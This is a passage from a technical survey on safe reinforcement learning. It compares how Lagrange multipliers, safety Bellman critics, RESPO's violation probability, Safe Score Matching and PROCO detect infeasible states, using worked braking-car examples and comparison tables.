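The argument about accuracy is stronger for active constraints, where the estimated cost value scatters around the limit of 10 and rarely equals it exactly. The multiplier changes only a little at each update and stays close to a positive value. In the one-step braking problem with effort a² and s = 0.6, even a consistent error of +0.05 moves that value only from 1.2 to 1.3. The multiplier therefore distinguishes active constraints from inactive ones well, which is a different task from detecting infeasible states.

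Unlike an average of cost estimates, the multiplier also changes the policy. As λ(s) rises, training puts more weight on safety at s, so a violation late in training is better evidence that s is infeasible than an early one. But the critic estimates late violations directly, while a large multiplier may have built up from early ones.

### A value for the safest policy

Under the constraint in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, a state s is infeasible exactly when C*(s), the lowest cost value that any policy can reach from s, exceeds 10. Learning C* requires one change to an ordinary cost critic, which adds the present cost to 0.99 times the estimated cost value of the policy's next action. The critic for C* instead uses the next action with the lowest estimated cost value, whether or not the policy would take it.

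The same change works for the safety value function. The critic then learns V*(s), the lowest safety value that any policy can reach, from the equation behind the grid method:

V*(s) = max{h(s), minimum over actions of V*(s′)}.

This is the safety Bellman equation, in which s′ is the next state.

V* distinguishes the two cars discussed earlier, whose multipliers grew at the same rate. It is −10 for the car whose policy fails to stop within 20 m and +5 for the car only 5 m from the obstacle, so its sign classifies both correctly.

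The critic can learn this without observing a complete emergency stop. With steps of 0.1 s and full braking at 5 m/s², stopping from 10 m/s takes 20 steps. If exploration chooses full braking at random in one step out of ten, the probability of 20 such steps in a row is 10⁻²⁰. But the safety Bellman equation links one step to the next, so the critic can combine full-braking steps from different episodes. Dual ascent cannot combine steps this way, because it uses the constraint violation of a whole policy. The data must still include hard braking at suitable speeds and distances, or the critic has to extrapolate.

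Taking the minimum over noisy estimates biases the result downward. If five actions are equally safe and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the lowest estimate is too low by 1.16 on average. This makes states look safer than they are, so the detector misses some infeasible ones. An incomplete search over actions has the opposite effect because it may overlook the safest action.

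A safety critic can also evaluate individual actions. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* describes controllers that let a task policy act only if the critic's value for the proposed action is below a small threshold, and otherwise switch to a safe policy. A state-dependent multiplier has one value for each state, so it cannot be used to choose between actions in that state.

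### Discounting and the zero level

The safety Bellman equation has more than one solution. If no violation anywhere exceeds 50 m, V = 100 in every state satisfies it, because max{h(s), 100} is always 100. The grid method described earlier starts from V = h and reaches the right solution, but a neural network with other starting values may not. Discounting removes the extra solutions because each update then multiplies the largest difference between any two candidate functions by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to the same solution from any starting values.

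The survey gives two discounting rules. Akametalu and colleagues use

V(s) = max{h(s), γ·minimum over actions of V(s′)},

and Fisac and colleagues use the form already described for Yu and colleagues' critic, here with a minimum over actions:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·h(s) + γ·max{h(s), minimum over actions of V(s′)}.

The following values are for a car at 10 m/s, with full braking at 5 m/s², steps of 0.1 s and γ = 0.99.

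| Value | 9.5 m from the obstacle (infeasible) | 10.5 m from the obstacle (feasible) |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Akametalu's rule | +0.4 | 0 |
| Fisac's rule | −0.2 | −1.2 |

Akametalu's rule gives the right sign at 9.5 m, but it gives every feasible state a value of exactly zero because discounting shrinks the values of an endless safe future towards zero. Any positive estimation error causes a false alarm, so a practical test needs a threshold slightly above zero. Fisac's rule leaves a margin inside the feasible set but moves the boundary to 9.3 m. According to the survey, Fisac's rule converges faster, and discounting under either rule may change which action is best.

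Randomness causes a further problem because the recursion averages over outcomes. If half the runs from a state stop 4 m short and half overshoot by 1 m, the average worst violation is −1.5 m, so the state looks feasible even though half the runs crash.

### Using divergence without a threshold

Some algorithms rely on diverging multipliers but don't use them to classify states. The survey describes Yu and colleagues' method as one of these. The policy minimises −V(s) + λ(s)·g(s), where V(s) is the expected reward. At an infeasible state, λ(s) grows until the reward is negligible in comparison, so the policy is then trained only to reduce the violation.

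How large λ(s) must be depends on how much reward is at stake. If the rewards of any two policies from s differ by at most R, a policy that minimises this expression has a violation of at most

δ(s) + R/λ(s),

because no gain in reward could make up for a larger one. In the simplified braking problem, where the effort a² ranges from 0 to 25, a multiplier of 10 guarantees an overshoot within 2.5 m of the minimum, and a multiplier of 1,000 guarantees one within 2.5 cm.

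The lack of a reliable threshold does no harm here because no yes-or-no decision is involved. An unnecessarily large multiplier at a feasible state may also be harmless. The survey defines h to be nonnegative, so g(s) is zero wherever the policy is safe, and the size of λ(s) makes no difference there. But with a signed constraint value, as in the braking examples, an excessive multiplier rewards unnecessary slack and makes the policy too cautious.

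### A learned probability of violation

Ganai and colleagues estimate feasibility explicitly. Their method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), learns the probability φ(s) that a trajectory from s ever violates the constraint. If I(s) is 1 when s itself violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, then

φ(s) = max{I(s), E[φ(s′)]}.

The probability of a violation is 1 in a state that already violates the constraint. In any other state, it is the average of the probabilities at the possible next states. This calculation is valid because I(s) can only be 0 or 1. It is not valid for a safety value measured in metres, which is why RESPO can handle random systems, unlike the ordinary safety value.

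The network's estimate, p(s), includes a discount factor, so a violation that is certain to happen in t steps gives p(s) = γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, p(s) is 0.82 for a violation 20 steps ahead and 0.5 for one 69 steps ahead.

RESPO uses p(s) to weight two objectives in the Lagrangian:

E[ (1 − p(s))·(−V(s) + λ·C(s)) + p(s)·C(s) ],

where C(s) is the cost value under the current policy and λ does not depend on the state. When p(s) is 0, this is the usual Lagrangian, and when p(s) is 1, only the cost remains. Dividing by 1 − p(s) shows that the weight on cost relative to reward is

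λ + p(s)/(1 − p(s)).

The odds of a violation therefore act as a state-dependent multiplier on top of the shared one. They equal 1 at p = 0.5 and 9 at p = 0.9 and grow without limit as p approaches 1. Discounting weakens the effect, so an unavoidable violation 20 steps ahead adds only 4.5.

The λ update also contains the factor 1 − p(s), so infeasible states with p(s) near 1 contribute little to the growth of λ. But costs are never negative and the limit on them is zero, so a correct update cannot lower λ. RESPO caps it at λ_max.

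RESPO trains p(s) using the next state the agent actually reached rather than the safest one it could have reached. By itself, p(s) would therefore describe the current policy and share the weakness of the cost value. Ganai and colleagues address this by setting the learning rates so that the policy learns faster than p, and p learns faster than λ. If p is wrongly high at a feasible state, the objective puts most of its weight on cost there, the policy becomes safe, and p falls. Early failures therefore have no lasting effect on p, though they can have one on a running total of violations.

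In tests, both raising and lowering the learning rate for p led to low reward. Ganai and colleagues explain that if p learns too fast, it settles on the probability under a policy that is still poor, and if it learns too slowly, λ has time to become very large.

Even a perfect estimate of φ(s) may exceed the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve, because RESPO defines the safest policy as the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose one policy always takes a single dangerous step, and another has a 10 per cent chance of taking 50. Ignoring discounting, their expected costs are 1 and 5. Under RESPO's definition, the first policy is the safest, and φ(s) is 1 because that policy always violates the constraint. The survey instead defines φ as the lowest achievable violation probability, which would be 0.1 here. In deterministic systems, both definitions identify the same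 feasible states.

Expected cost has an advantage once the agent is in an infeasible state. An agent that minimises only its worst violation has no reason to avoid further violations that are no worse, whereas cumulative cost counts every violation. Ganai and colleagues prove that, in deterministic systems, minimising cumulative cost leads the agent back to the feasible set whenever that is possible and γ is close enough to 1. For example, an agent may be able to either escape after five dangerous steps or stay and take one dangerous step in every ten. With γ = 0.99, the cumulative cost is at most 4.9 for escaping and at least 9.5 for staying. With γ = 0.95, the cost of staying may be as little as 1.5, so the guarantee no longer applies.

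The RESPO experiments include *Feasible Actor-Critic*, with its cost limit set to zero, as a baseline. RESPO achieved the best balance of reward and violations across the simulated robot tasks, while *Feasible Actor-Critic* generally produced cautious policies that earned less reward. Part of that caution may come from the zero limit, under which multipliers cannot fall. The experiments measured the trained policies' reward and violations, so they don't establish whether p(s) or λ(s) better detects infeasible states.

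| Signal | What it estimates | Natural threshold | Likely errors near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost value of the current policy | Expected discounted cost | The cost limit | False alarms where the policy is poor |
| Multiplier λ(s) | Violations accumulated during training | None | Misses where growth is slow; false alarms where safety costs much reward or the policy learned late |
| V*, learned with Akametalu's rule | Lowest worst violation, reduced by delay | Zero in theory, slightly above zero in practice | False alarms from small estimation errors |
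| V*, learned with Fisac's rule | Lowest worst violation, mixed with present safety | Zero | Misses from discounting; false alarms from an incomplete search over actions |
| RESPO's p(s) | Discounted probability of a violation | Zero in deterministic systems; otherwise the designer must choose | Misses where the violation is far ahead; false alarms where the policy is poor |

### Feasibility tests in recent methods

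Some recent work still uses multiplier networks, including Seo's 2025 thesis, which used one as a training penalty. Several newer methods instead identify feasible states with a learned safety value. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) trains a critic Q(s, a) to estimate the worst violation if the agent takes action a in state s and then behaves as safely as possible. If the lowest Q(s, a) over the actions is zero or below, the method treats s as feasible and steers the policy towards higher reward among actions with Q(s, a) ≤ 0. Otherwise, it steers the policy towards lower Q(s, a). The policy is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps and can represent separate good options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

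The method approximates the minimum by trying one action from the policy and several random variations of it. For a given critic, this can only overestimate the minimum, so it tends to cause false alarms. In a simulated quadrotor task, increasing the number of candidates from 8 to 32 eliminated the observed violations, but the quadrotor ended farther from its target.

Li and colleagues also prove how critic errors affect the test. If the critic is never wrong by more than ε, the test misses only infeasible states with V* between 0 and ε when the threshold is zero, and misses none when the threshold is −ε. For the car at 10 m/s, a threshold of −0.7 m removes the misses that Fisac's rule causes. With an exact critic, the same threshold would cause false alarms between 10 and 10.7 m.

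A bound on the critic's error does not give a similar threshold for λ(s), because the size of λ(s) also depends on the reward and how long training runs. But the bound is hard to obtain. Li and colleagues assume it in their proof, keep the threshold at zero in their experiments, and describe learning an accurate safety critic during training as an open problem.

They also score safety predictions by classifying a set of starting states with each method's learned safety estimate, then running that method's policy from those states to see which are safe. In a three-dimensional quadrotor task and a task with a simulated F16 aircraft, the states that *Safe Score Matching* accepted were safe more often than those accepted by any other method. In a two-dimensional quadrotor task, it accepted the fewest states, and RESPO accepted more with fewer errors.

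These scores measure safety under each method's own policy, so a feasible state can count as unsafe. The false-safe rate is the percentage of accepted states that are unsafe. If a detector accepts all 900 safe states in a sample of 1,000 and 10 of the 100 unsafe ones, its false-safe rate is 1.1 per cent, but it misses 10 per cent of the unsafe states.

Another experiment in the paper shows how a poor policy could make a multiplier grow even when the constraint can be satisfied. In HalfCheetah, a running task with a speed limit, two of five runs of Yu and colleagues' algorithm exceeded the limit at almost every step. *Safe Score Matching* stayed within it almost perfectly in all five of its runs, so the limit was achievable. With an accurate critic, dual ascent would still have kept raising the multipliers in the two failed runs until they reached any cap.

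Detection is harder when the training data contain no violations. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, give the example of an operator who stops a robot just before each collision. The last recorded state is safe, but the robot would have crashed without the intervention. Every recorded cost is zero, so no violation would raise a multiplier trained on these data with a cost limit of zero.

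Their method, PROCO, generates the missing violations in simulation. A large language model writes a cost function from a verbal description of the constraint, with instructions to mark states close to a violation as unsafe too. If a few real unsafe examples exist, the function must identify all of them. PROCO also has the language model revise the function if the share of safe data marked as unsafe is outside a chosen range. Several learned models of the dynamics then simulate trajectories from the recorded states, and PROCO keeps those that contain a violation.

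PROCO trains its safety value on the recorded and simulated data with Fisac's rule. For simulated steps, it uses the most dangerous next state that any of the models predicts. Xue and colleagues assume that the true next state is always among the predictions and that every infeasible state leads to a violation within a fixed number of steps. They prove that every infeasible state then gets a positive value if γ is close enough to 1. The theorem does not limit how many feasible states also get positive values.

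The condition on γ matters because PROCO gives all safe states one value of h and all unsafe states another. If these values are −1 and 1, a state from which the agent can delay a violation by at most t steps has the value 2γᵗ − 1. With γ = 0.99, this is positive only up to t = 68, so the detector would miss infeasible states with longer delays. The stricter cost function shortens the delay, which also leaves less time for model errors to build up, but it makes some feasible states look infeasible.

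Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with few or no recorded violations. They report that adding it to several existing algorithms reduced violations and improved safety performance by more than 400 per cent. These results measure the performance of the trained policies, so the accuracy of the feasibility labels would need a separate test.
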